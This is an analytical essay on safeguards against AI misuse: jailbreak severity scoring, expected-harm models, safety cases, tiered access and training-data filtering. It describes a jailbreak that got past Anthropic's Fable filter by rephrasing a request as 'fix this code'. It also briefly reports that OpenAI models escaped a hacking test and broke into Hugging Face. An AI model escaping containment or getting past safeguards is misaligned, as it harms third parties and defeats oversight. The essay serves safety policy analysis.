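Anthropic passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so the harm prevented (*H*) and the benefit lost (*B*) in the earlier inequality are only the differences between Fable's answer and Opus's. For the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, both should be close to zero, since Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could also identify them. The filter can prevent real harm only when Fable would find a flaw that Opus would miss.

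Those are also the flaws that defenders most want to find. Scientific American reports that Mozilla used an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find 271 vulnerabilities that it fixed in one version of its Firefox browser. Earlier work with the weaker Opus 4.6 helped find 22 security-sensitive bugs in another version. The two figures may not be directly comparable, but they suggest how much a defender can lose when switched to a weaker model.

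### The Wassenaar precedent

Moussouris had seen a similar mistake before. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among 42 countries to control exports of weapons and dual-use technology. In 2013 its members added controls on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it also covered people who reported vulnerabilities to a foreign company or helped one during an attack. They might have had to wait for an export licence while the attack continued. Moussouris joined the American experts who renegotiated the text and eventually won exemptions for defensive work. The renegotiation lasted from 2013 to 2017, according to Techzine.

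A government control that covers a technique will also restrict people who use it for defence, unless the rule exempts them. Moussouris and Swire both draw a parallel with the 1990s, when the United States treated strong encryption as a munition. Moussouris recalls that browsers and web services shipped with weak encryption as a result, which made data easy to steal.

The precedent is less helpful for designing a filter. A law can exempt defensive work because officials can ask who is exporting what to whom, and prosecute people who lie. A filter has to decide within seconds, usually from the text alone, and attackers can also describe their work as defensive. Anthropic's closest equivalent to an exemption would depend on the customer's identity, and the company says it will keep blocking the high-risk tasks until it has better ways to limit them to "known good actors".

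### How bad is a jailbreak?

Much of the argument was about whether this jailbreak was serious, and the two sides had no common scale for judging severity. Anthropic proposed a scale with four criteria and was drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Even experts work much faster |
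| Breadth | Works for one narrow target | Works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many attempts | Works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | Needs specialist knowledge | Already widely known |

In the July draft, the scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the level but not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated level 0, no matter how easy or widely known it is.

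Under this rule, the level assigned in the Fable case would depend on the capability gain, which is what the two sides disagreed about. "Fix this code" is easy to type, works on many programs and has been widely known since June, so it might score high on the last three criteria. But if Anthropic's tests are right, the capability gain was zero, and so is the level. If Sacks is right that the bypass gave access to Mythos's abilities, the level would be near the top. Somebody still has to measure the gain, and a government is unlikely to rely only on the developer's own tests.

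Capability gain is measured relative to the other tools available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it in December 2021 would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would be rated level 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. That is reasonable for a flaw that people have had years to fix. It is less reassuring when the baseline rises because rival models have become more dangerous, since each developer can then cite the others' models to rate its own jailbreaks as harmless.

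Anthropic also stands to benefit from a scale that would rank its own incident as minor. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agrees that the bypass was minor at most, though it admits to knowing few of the specifics. It describes the proposal as an attempt to write rules for the whole industry. Anthropic did make it easier for outsiders to check its safeguards by opening an unpaid programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises the programme because researchers need not sign a confidentiality agreement and may publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme does not cover jailbreaks for biological or chemical weapons.

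In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls it "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft. It has nearly the same four criteria, each scored from 0 to 3, and capability gain again matters most. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises people not to rely on the framework in the meantime, so the industry still has no settled standard six months after the dispute.

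### Marcus's opposite conclusion

Most people who thought the government was asking for the impossible concluded that it should ask for less. In *Trump asks the impossible of Anthropic*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agrees that the demand was impossible to meet but blames the technology. He and Katie Conrad had written in January 2024 that every guardrail so far was either too restrictive or too permissive. He thinks this is still true, because systems that write by predicting the next word "simply aren't built for safety". In his view, society must either curtail large language models until someone finds a better technology or "live with consequences".

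Marcus is more consistent than the government was, because he regards this as a problem with all generative AI, not with Anthropic. Recalling one company's model leaves people free to use its competitors' models. But his remedy would be harder to carry out than a recall, because nobody can withdraw open-weight models people have already downloaded.

His choice also depends on how bad the consequences are. Society can tolerate the known results of the Fable bypass, which were some repairs, some test scripts and one demonstration that a much smaller model could also write. A universal jailbreak that gave criminals all of Mythos 5's capabilities would be a much better reason to curtail the technology. When Fable returned, Anthropic said that nobody had found such a jailbreak, though it had already warned that someone probably would.

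## The case that partial safeguards are enough when harm is bounded

A bank could end card fraud by refusing every payment, but it accepts some fraud because losing all those payments would cost far more. Defenders of partial safeguards think about AI misuse in the same way. They accept that some attackers will get through, and want to know how much harm to expect when that happens.

### Expected harm as a product

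Expected harm is the average harm across all possible outcomes, with likelier outcomes counting for more. For example, a 1 in 100 chance of losing $1,000 is an expected loss of $10. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculate the expected harm from each kind of attack by multiplying the number of attempts a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from each success. They then subtract the harm that the same kind of attack would do without AI.

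A safeguard affects only part of the chance of success, so it helps to split that chance in two: the chance of getting past the safeguards, and the chance that the model's help then leads to a completed attack. This gives

added harm = *N* × *b* × (*c* − *c₀*) × *L*.

*N* is the number of attackers a year, *b* is the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, and *L* is the loss per completed attack. An attacker completes an attack with probability *c* with the model's help and *c₀* without it. Attackers stopped by the safeguards are no better off than they would have been without the model, so the model adds nothing to the losses they cause.

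Here is an example with invented numbers. Each year 1,000 people try to use a model for invoice fraud, and 5%, or 50, get past the safeguards. With the model's help, 20% of the 50 complete a fraud, which makes 10 frauds. Without it, 8% would have succeeded, which makes 4. The model therefore adds 6 frauds a year, which cost $300,000 at $50,000 each.

Without safeguards, the model would help all 1,000 people and add 120 frauds, or $6 million. The safeguards prevent 95% of that added harm even though 50 people get past them every year. If a million honest customers each gain $10 a year from the model, after allowing for wrongly refused requests, the benefit is $10 million a year, and few people would withdraw the model over the remaining $300,000 of fraud.

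The factors are less stable than the example suggests. A helpful model may attract people who would never have tried fraud otherwise. If 500 newcomers have the same chance of success with the model, they complete 5 more frauds. All $250,000 is added harm, because none of them would have tried without the model.

The chance of completing an attack can also change faster than expected. Anterola and colleagues treat an attack as a series of stages that must all succeed, so the chance of completing it is the product of the chances at each stage. With five stages and a 60% chance at each, the attacker succeeds about 8% of the time. If a model raises each chance to 80%, that rises to about 33%, so modest help at every stage roughly quadruples the number of completed attacks.

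The easiest term to abuse is *c₀*, which stands for what would have happened anyway. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, warn that attackers who fail with one company's model could look for another that will help them. If they can find one, *c₀* is high, and the formula assigns little added harm to any one model. That is correct for a single company's decision. But as with the severity scale for jailbreaks, companies with equally unsafe models can each argue that the others would have allowed the harm anyway, although together they cause all of it. Anterola and colleagues note that Google DeepMind concedes a version of this in its safety framework, which it says can protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

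### Limits on attempts

The chance of getting past the safeguards depends on how often an attacker can try. Suppose a jailbreak works once in 1,000 tries. The chance that it fails 1,000 times in a row is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so an attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one success. If the provider closes the account after ten tries, the chance of at least one success falls to 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%, even though the filter is no better than before.

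The attacker can open more accounts. A hundred accounts with ten tries each bring the chance back to 63%, so the limit's strength depends on how hard it is to open an account. This takes a few minutes if the provider asks only for an email address, but is much harder if it requires a verified identity, particularly if it keeps a record of whom it has banned.

The provider also can't count attacks directly, only requests that look suspicious. If its filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, an honest programmer who sends 1,000 requests will get ten flags on average. A rule that closes accounts at the tenth flag would then shut out about half of these programmers. The provider can use a gentler rule, such as a suspension followed by a warning, but that also gives attackers more tries.

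Attackers may also share what they find. If 1,000 of them make ten attempts each, at least one will almost certainly succeed. If that person publishes a jailbreak that works reliably, a limit on attempts won't stop others from using it before the provider finds and fixes it. The need to find such jailbreaks is partly why Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days.

### Layers that fail together

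Defence in depth also relies on multiplication. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, only 0.1% of attacks get through all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) criticises the way everyone recommends layers without working out how much each one contributes, and it starts from this calculation. If one trick defeats all three layers, their failures are not independent. The second and third layers then contribute nothing, and up to 10% of attacks get through.

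*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes the same point with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. The combined failure rate is still 10% if they always fail together, but it would be 1 in 10 billion if they failed independently.

Real layers are somewhere in between, and even a small overlap in what they miss matters. Suppose that 2 attacks in 100 use a trick that defeats all three layers, and that the layers fail independently on the rest. If each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall, slightly more than 2% get through all three, about 20 times as many as with full independence. Almost all of those attacks use the trick.

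A mediocre second layer can add more protection than a good one if it fails independently of the first. Suppose the first layer misses 10% of attacks. If the second layer misses 5% of attacks, and the first layer misses all of those too, 5% get through. If the second layer instead misses 30% but fails independently of the first, only 3% get through.

Refusal training and a filter are likely to fail together if the developer trained both on the same collection of jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues recommend checking several things, including the prompt, the model's reasoning, its answer and its internal activity. An identity check differs even more from these, because clever wording has no effect on it.

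The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares defence in depth to infection control, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing together reduce a risk that none of them eliminates. The comparison makes AI safeguards look stronger than they are, because attackers, unlike viruses, search for weaknesses. A layer's 10% miss rate is an average over the attacks that testers tried. If one of those attacks defeats every layer, real attackers will learn to use it and drop the others, and the average will no longer predict how often they succeed.

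### From test results to a claim about risk

A developer who wants to rely on partial safeguards has to show that the remaining risk is small enough. In aviation and medicine, companies do this with a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Shah and colleagues distinguish two kinds of safety case for AI misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model isn't capable of giving dangerous help. Once the model is capable of it, the developer needs a case based on the model's safeguards.

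*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through such a case for a hypothetical company. The company sets out to show that its assistant adds no more than a certain amount of expected harm a year. It describes the attacker as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on an attempt. It needs a separate argument, based on expert assessment, that the assistant doesn't raise the risk above the limit in any other way.

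Next, experts write a set of requests that such a novice would need answered. A red team, whose members are paid to break the safeguards, tries to get the answers. Graders score each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). They then plot a curve for each red team member that relates hours of work to requests answered.

Constant bans would waste the testers' time, so the company lets them keep their accounts. It tells them when they would have been banned and adds the time it would take to get a new account. A second team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks.

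The company then converts time into risk. Clymer and colleagues assume that safeguards only delay attackers, who eventually reach the same chance of success as before unless the attempt takes so long that they give up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 200 novices a year attempt a certain attack. Using the model without safeguards, they need 10 weeks to reach a 5% chance of success. The red team's results suggest that getting past the safeguards would take them another 20 weeks. Without any model, they would need 40 weeks.

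| | Weeks needed | Novices who persist that long | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without safeguards | 10 | 40 | 2 |
| Model with safeguards | 30 | 4 | 0.2 |
| No model | 40 | 2 | 0.1 |

The protected model adds 0.1 successes a year, or one every ten years. If each success does $20 million of damage, the added harm is $2 million a year, against $38 million for the unprotected model. A company that set its limit at $5 million a year could release the protected model but not the unprotected one.

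In this example, a breakable safeguard would still reduce the added harm to zero if it took more than 30 weeks to evade, because novices would save time by working without the model.

The estimate becomes outdated once the public starts looking for jailbreaks, so testing continues after release. The hypothetical company pays for reports of jailbreaks, buys jailbreaks on black markets when a novice could afford them, and retrains its models and filters every day. If the forecast risk approaches the limit, the company has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

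To see whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats every safeguard. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the limit because attackers still needed time to prepare. They acknowledge that this approach would not work for an attack that takes only days, and that a safety case is hard to make when a few answers are enough to cause serious harm.

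Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with very uncertain inputs. They say that some of its assumptions are false, but that a company can choose values that overstate the risk. One assumption is that the number of attempts stays fixed, although a capable model may encourage more people to try. Another is that novices ask the same questions in the same order as they would without safeguards. This is false for an attacker who splits the task into harmless parts, so the red team has to try that as well.

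The case also depends heavily on the red team's skill. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2026 that the results vary with who the testers are, how long they have and which tools they may use. The AI Security Institute, whose staff helped write the example, recommends in its principles that outsiders gather the evidence or at least assess it. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which summarises the work, presents the method as one option among several.

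### What developers count as sufficient

Somebody still has to choose the limit, and developers' published standards are vague about it. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to release very capable models until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks of severe harm. AI Lab Watch objects in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough. In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

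The other leading companies' standards are no more exact. Shah and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, want safety cases to show that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low". Anterola and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's framework as setting its threshold for cyberattacks at "additional expected harm at severe scale". They report that Anthropic put off setting a threshold for cyberattacks, then dropped the category from its framework in February 2026 without having set one. In June, Anthropic defended Fable 5 partly by saying that its safeguards made the risk comparable to that of models already in use. An outsider can't check any of these standards without knowing what number the company has in mind.

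Anterola and colleagues propose defining a common minimum by expected harm per year, which would vary with how widely a company releases a model. They compare their estimates with laws in California and New York, which cover risks that contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. Those figures define how large a catastrophe is, but a safety case also needs a limit on how likely one can be.

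### Losses that are limited and repeated

The argument for partial safeguards works well for fraud. Frauds are frequent and each one does limited damage, so a company can compare the number it forecast with the number that occur. In the first example, the company expected 10 completed frauds among the people who got past its safeguards. If investigators trace 40 to its model, the company knows the forecast was wrong and can tighten its filter before the losses become much larger. Insurance and refunds can also repair much of the damage.

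AI Lab Watch makes a similar argument about more serious misuse. If a company runs a model on its own servers, it will probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse occurs, and can then withdraw the model. This is plausible for attacks that criminals build up gradually, but less so for an attacker who prepares quietly and needs to succeed only once.

Even frequent harm is hard to measure. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion), whereas the FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses in 2024. A forecast based on such figures could be badly wrong, but as long as losses continue, a company can use them to correct it.

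### When one success is too many

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 people a year want a model's help to start a pandemic. Safeguards stop 99% of them, and for each person who gets through, the model raises the chance of success by 1 in 1,000. The chance that the model causes a pandemic in a given year is then 20 × 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 5,000. If the pandemic would kill 10 million people, the expected harm is 2,000 deaths a year, although the model would probably cause no deaths for centuries. Few people would accept a product that killed 2,000 people every year.

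We can't tell from experience whether the estimate is right. If it is, the chance of ten years without a pandemic is 99.8%; if the true risk is ten times higher, the chance is still 98%. To be 95% confident from experience that the risk is below 1 in 5,000 a year, we would need about 15,000 pandemic-free years. So the estimate must come from expert judgement and models of how an attack might work. When Anterola and colleagues applied their method to biological attacks, they found too little evidence to support a numerical limit.

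Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the strongest version of this objection. He imagines that in the 1930s physicists had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Among billions of people, a few would use it out of hatred, for extortion or just to see what would happen, and they would be enough to destroy hundreds of cities. Real nuclear bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom thinks we were lucky, and that some future invention may be as easy to use as his imaginary bomb.

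He argues that the more destructive an attack is, the more difficult it can be to carry out and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build a small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a pathogen that kills billions, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years, because it would take only one such group. Limiting the harm per attack is not enough if attacks are very easy, because a bomb that destroys one city threatens civilisation when hundreds of people can build one.

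Under the product formula, two successes are twice as bad as one, which hides this problem. When one success is a catastrophe, the important number is the chance that at least one attacker succeeds. The attackers in this table are also invented.

| Attackers | Each one's chance of success in a year | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | over 99.99% |
| 500 | 1% | 99.3% |
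| 10 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Stopping half of the attackers halves the risk if there are ten weak ones but does almost nothing if there are 1,000 capable ones, and nobody knows which case a future technology will resemble. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of people who want mass destruction would reduce the risk from such a technology by only about 5% to 10%. He reasons that we don't know, even to within a factor of 1,000, how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation, so halving their number would rarely change the outcome.

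Bostrom doesn't claim that such an invention exists, and regards the question as open. The economist Robin Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that he had yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He also warned against making policy for very unlikely extreme cases. That warning matters because Bostrom's general remedy is also extreme, including surveillance close enough to intercept anyone who begins to prepare an attack, which he admits could help despots stay in power. But the absence of a trend is weak evidence about a technology that would be dangerous because it broke with the past.

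### What delay is worth

Partial safeguards can still help in the worst of these cases if they are strong. If they cut each attacker's chance of success from 1% to 0.01%, the chance that at least one of the 1,000 succeeds in a given year falls from near certainty to about 9.5%. That is still terrible, but the chance of getting through five years without a catastrophe rises from practically zero to 61%.

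Delaying misuse is valuable if people use the time to develop a vaccine or another defence. Bostrom agrees that it can help to "buy a little time". He points out that a dangerous technology may at first require specialised equipment and skills, so that for several years only a small group can use it. Screening that group more closely could noticeably reduce the risk while others work on more lasting protection. AI safeguards that keep novices from getting expert help would prolong this period.

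Delay is less useful if no defence arrives. Bostrom warns that for some technologies, protection may be much harder to develop than the means of destruction and may never catch up. If the chance of a catastrophe is 9.5% each year, the chance of at least one reaches 63% after ten years and 95% after thirty.

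## The case for controlling access or removing knowledge instead of judging requests

AI developers can reserve a model's most dangerous abilities for people they have approved, or build a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge. Either way, nobody has to work out from a message what the user intends. Pharmacists similarly require a prescription for morphine and do not stock some drugs at all, rather than guessing from a customer's face whether he will misuse them.

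### Deciding by who asks

A vaccine researcher might ask a model which features human antibodies recognise on a virus's surface. Someone who wanted to alter a virus to evade antibodies might ask the same question. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Evžen Wybitul proposes that providers answer such questions only for people with the right credentials.

In Wybitul's scheme, experts first sort a subject into content categories by risk. In his example, anybody could ask about basic biology, but users would have to prove their identity to get protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR and have a biosafety certificate to ask about viral surface proteins. The experts would split a broad topic, like growing a dangerous pathogen, into parts such as buying, culturing and purifying it, because honest people need some of these far more often than others. Wybitul points out that the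 Chemical Weapons Convention already does this to some extent, since it lists the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons.

The provider then checks credentials. Commercial services can verify a person's identity for a one-time fee of less than $2. This check mainly deters misuse and leaves a record for investigators. For the most dangerous categories, the provider would rely on certificates that governments already issue to people who handle dangerous pathogens.

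While the model answers, a classifier identifies the category the answer belongs to. If the user lacks the credential for that category, the system refuses and tells them which credential would unlock the answer. If the classification is uncertain, the system can answer anyway and keep a fuller record. The classifier can still make mistakes, but it only has to recognise a subject, which is easier than recognising an intention.

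The earlier inequality shows the value of checking credentials. In the same example, 1 in 10,000 senders is malicious and the answer is worth $10 to each of the others. Suppose 90% of the honest senders pass a credential check, but only 1% of the malicious ones do.

| | Share who are malicious | Harm per malicious request above which blocking pays |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, without a check | 1 in 10,000 | $99,990 |
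| People who pass the check | about 1 in 900,000 | about $9 million |
| People who do not pass | about 1 in 1,000 | about $10,100 |

If a malicious request does $1 million of expected harm, a provider that judges requests by their text alone should refuse everyone. With the check, it can answer the people who pass and refuse the rest. This is a large improvement, but the provider still refuses one honest person in ten and answers one malicious person in a hundred.

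Wybitul argues that honest users can only gain from the scheme where a model now refuses everyone, because it gives them a chance to prove themselves. They lose some convenience where the model now answers everyone. To estimate how much, he imagines a crude system that demands credentials for every question about pathogens. Using Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude, he calculates that this would affect 0.85% of queries. For comparison, he cites a set of Anthropic filters that wrongly refused about 0.5%. The burden would be uneven, since most people would never meet the check, while a microbiology student might meet it every day.

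The scheme would also hinder decomposition, because an attacker would need a credential to get answers to many ordinary questions about virology. Wybitul concedes that some harmful projects may consist entirely of parts that honest users need.

An attacker may also try to disguise an answer so that the classifier mislabels its subject. Wybitul therefore suggests building the categories into the model itself. The model's knowledge of virology would sit in a separate "expert module" that switches on only when needed. A program outside the model would detect this and check the user's credentials before letting the answer continue. An attacker who kept the module switched off would also lose access to the knowledge he wanted. Wybitul had not built such a model and describes the method as entirely theoretical.

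### Restricted models in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI introduced simpler versions of tiered access, mainly for computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations that protect important software. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that opening such a model to more people would require safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

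Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives some idea of what the public version of a model, Fable, loses compared with the restricted version, Mythos. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research by AI agents, and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened, so most of the science on that test doesn't need the restricted version.

Security teams and life scientists can apply for access to Mythos through separate verification programmes. According to Anthropic, applicants to the security programme identify themselves, describe their work and attest that they have certain security controls in place. The company keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default.

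OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two levels above ordinary access, called Blue and Red. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test of advanced requests, such as requests for exploit chains or ways around a login. OpenAI ran the test on its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with and without Blue access, and on GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work that only Red customers can use.

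| | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | No application needed | Individuals and organisations | Organisations |
| Typical work | Code review and patching | Malware analysis, incident response | Penetration tests, writing exploits |
| Advanced requests completed | 1.5% | 2.0% | 95.0% |

Blue removes the filters around the model, but the model still refuses most of these requests because of its training. OpenAI had to train a different model to answer them. Even its previous security model, which only approved customers could use, had completed just 57.3% of them. These are OpenAI's own figures, and they measure how often the models complied, not how good their help was. There is some evidence that the help was good, because OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two unknown flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs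 on web pages, and reported them to Google.

Approved customers may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and may not share or resell their access. The extra permissions stay off until a customer turns them on. As of November 2026, Blue still did not reduce refusals on OpenAI's strongest general models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, so defenders with Blue access had to choose between the newest model and one that refused less often.

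A provider can also give users a model's results without giving them direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that misuse is most likely when people can prompt a model directly, and much less likely when they receive only a patch or an alert. For example, business customers can use Anthropic's Claude Security to have Mythos 5 scan their code. They get a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but they can't ask Mythos to write an exploit.

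This restricts an attacker a good deal, though not completely. Anyone can download open-source software, so a dishonest customer could submit a copy, and the list of flaws would be as useful to him as to the software's maintainers. He would still have to write the exploit himself or get it from another model.

### When the defender is locked out

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered that AI agents had broken into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff tried to use AI to reconstruct what the intruders had done from more than 17,000 recorded actions. They first sent the records to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands and malicious code. They then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they ran on their own computers, which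 helped them do in hours what would usually have taken days.

Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, describes an "asymmetry problem" with evidence from a break-in. The attacker and the defender cleaning up afterward may submit exactly the same file, and a filter that checks only the file can't distinguish between them. If the filter blocks it, the attacker has other options, such as a model without safeguards, but the defender may be stuck. Siddik does not claim that attackers and defenders usually send the same things.

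OpenAI later reported that its own models had carried out the break-in after escaping from a test of their hacking ability. Nobody had intended the break-in, so it was not misuse. OpenAI had run the test without its usual classifiers, but the filters on commercial models delayed the investigation.

Hugging Face's account covers only one company and doesn't show how often other defenders have the same trouble. But Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Hugging Face also said that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

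Tiered access is a good answer to this problem if the defender has it before the attack. Daybreak Blue is meant for tasks such as incident response and malware analysis, but OpenAI reviews each application, and a company with intruders in its network can't wait for that. Hugging Face advises others to choose a capable model that they can run themselves and have it ready in advance. Running the model themselves also keeps stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company. But as Siddik notes, such a model has no provider to filter its use, and attackers can run it too.

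### Who gets through and who stays outside

Attackers can steal the credentials that control access to a model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face collected several credentials used by its services, and if the company had held a key to a restricted model, they might have found that too. Siddik recommends that proof of a defender's role come from an independent issuer, expire, be easy to revoke and leave a record. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have a physical security key, so a stolen password alone is not enough to log in. For GPT-6 Cyber, its most capable security model, it also accepts requests only from approved internet addresses.

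These measures do not stop an insider. A biosafety certificate shows that someone is trained to handle a pathogen, not that they mean well, and trained people can do the most harm. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 came from a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who would presumably have passed any check of credentials.

The risk grows with the number of people who have access. Suppose each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of misusing that access or having it stolen. With 1,000 people, the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 10%. With 10,000 people (for example, 50 employees at each of 200 organisations), it is about 63%. That may be tolerable if a failure means one more hacked network, but not if it could mean a pandemic.

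A provider therefore has a reason to approve few people, and the ones it leaves out are mostly honest. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that by June 2026 organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and more than 200 companies and governments had received it. People who work alone have fewer options. Anthropic offers independent researchers only one of its three levels of access, and individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red. Wybitul raises a similar worry about biologists in countries that don't issue the right certificates, and suggests that providers could approve them individually in the meantime.

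Access control also reduces privacy, because it connects people's names to what they ask. A hospital investigating a break-in may not want to send another company a record of its weaknesses, let alone have that company store it for a month. Anthropic plans to let business customers keep the records on their own systems, where an automatic monitor would check them. Monitoring is hard to give up altogether because it is the main way to catch an insider.

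Above all, a provider can do nothing about somebody else's open-weight model with similar abilities.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Removing dangerous knowledge is more promising for open-weight models, because it leaves nothing for an attacker to unlock. *Deep Ignorance*, by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, tested the simplest method, filtering the training data. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove dangerous biology.

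Their filter searched for words on a list, such as "pathogen". The strict version discarded every document that contained at least two of them, which removed 8.4% of the documents from the main phase of training and 9.4% from the final phase. In a gentler version, a small language model checked the flagged documents from the final phase and kept those that seemed harmless, so only about 5% of that phase's documents were removed. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

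Measuring what a model doesn't know is difficult. The standard test of dangerous biology uses multiple-choice questions with four options, and always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Researchers testing models trained on filtered data dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model had to judge each answer separately, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance.

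The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of other subjects, reading and common sense, so most users should lose little from the filtering. A vaccine researcher may lose more, because they need the subject that was removed.

The filtered models also resisted learning the missing material when the researchers trained them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text on the forbidden subjects. Attackers can consistently undo earlier safeguards in open-weight models within several hundred steps, and even harmless training can undo some of them. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful material, soon stopped working when the researchers trained the model on unrelated text. Such training did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the forbidden subjects.

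Ten thousand steps is still not much. The whole attack took 17 hours on two processors, and the researchers admit that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect attackers to have more trouble finding good training material. The dataset used in the attack, together with related datasets and their test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make, and that dataset is only a fairly harmless substitute for real instructions.

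### Confining the knowledge to a removable part

A filter for training data makes the same two kinds of error as a filter for prompts: it misses some dangerous material and flags some that is harmless. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, note that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* can catch 98% of the dangerous documents, but when it does, only 44% of the documents it flags are dangerous. They wanted a method that tolerates such mistakes, so they let the model read everything, steered the dangerous knowledge into a small part of the model, and deleted that part afterwards.

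A model learns by making small changes to its parameters after each batch of text. To remove biology, Shilov and colleagues first reserve some parameters for it. Text they have labelled as biology can change only those parameters. When the model trains on text they are sure is about something else, they switch the reserved parameters off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Text without a clear label can change any parameter. But once the reserved parameters have begun to specialise in biology, unlabelled biology mostly changes them too. When the researchers set these parameters to zero, they therefore also remove much of the biology that the labels missed.

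They measured this effect with a small model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After the deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on about 1 million tokens of it.

They then removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model that they had trained on Wikipedia. The resulting model had less knowledge of biology than models trained on filtered text, including one whose filter had also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. It kept more knowledge of those neighbouring subjects than the model trained with that stricter filter, but its training needed about 5% more computing power to reach the same general ability.

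Shilov and colleagues also measured how much text it took to bring the missing biology back. They included RMU, an established method of unlearning.

| Method | Biology text needed to relearn the subject |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 13 million tokens |
| Filter that removed biology | 85 million tokens |
| Filter that also removed neighbouring subjects | 92 million tokens |
| Removable part | 92 million tokens |

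Both studies suggest that unlearning mostly hides knowledge, while filtering and deletion remove much more of it. But these models were too small for a meaningful test of dangerous knowledge, so Shilov and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text about biology. They describe the results as a proof of concept.

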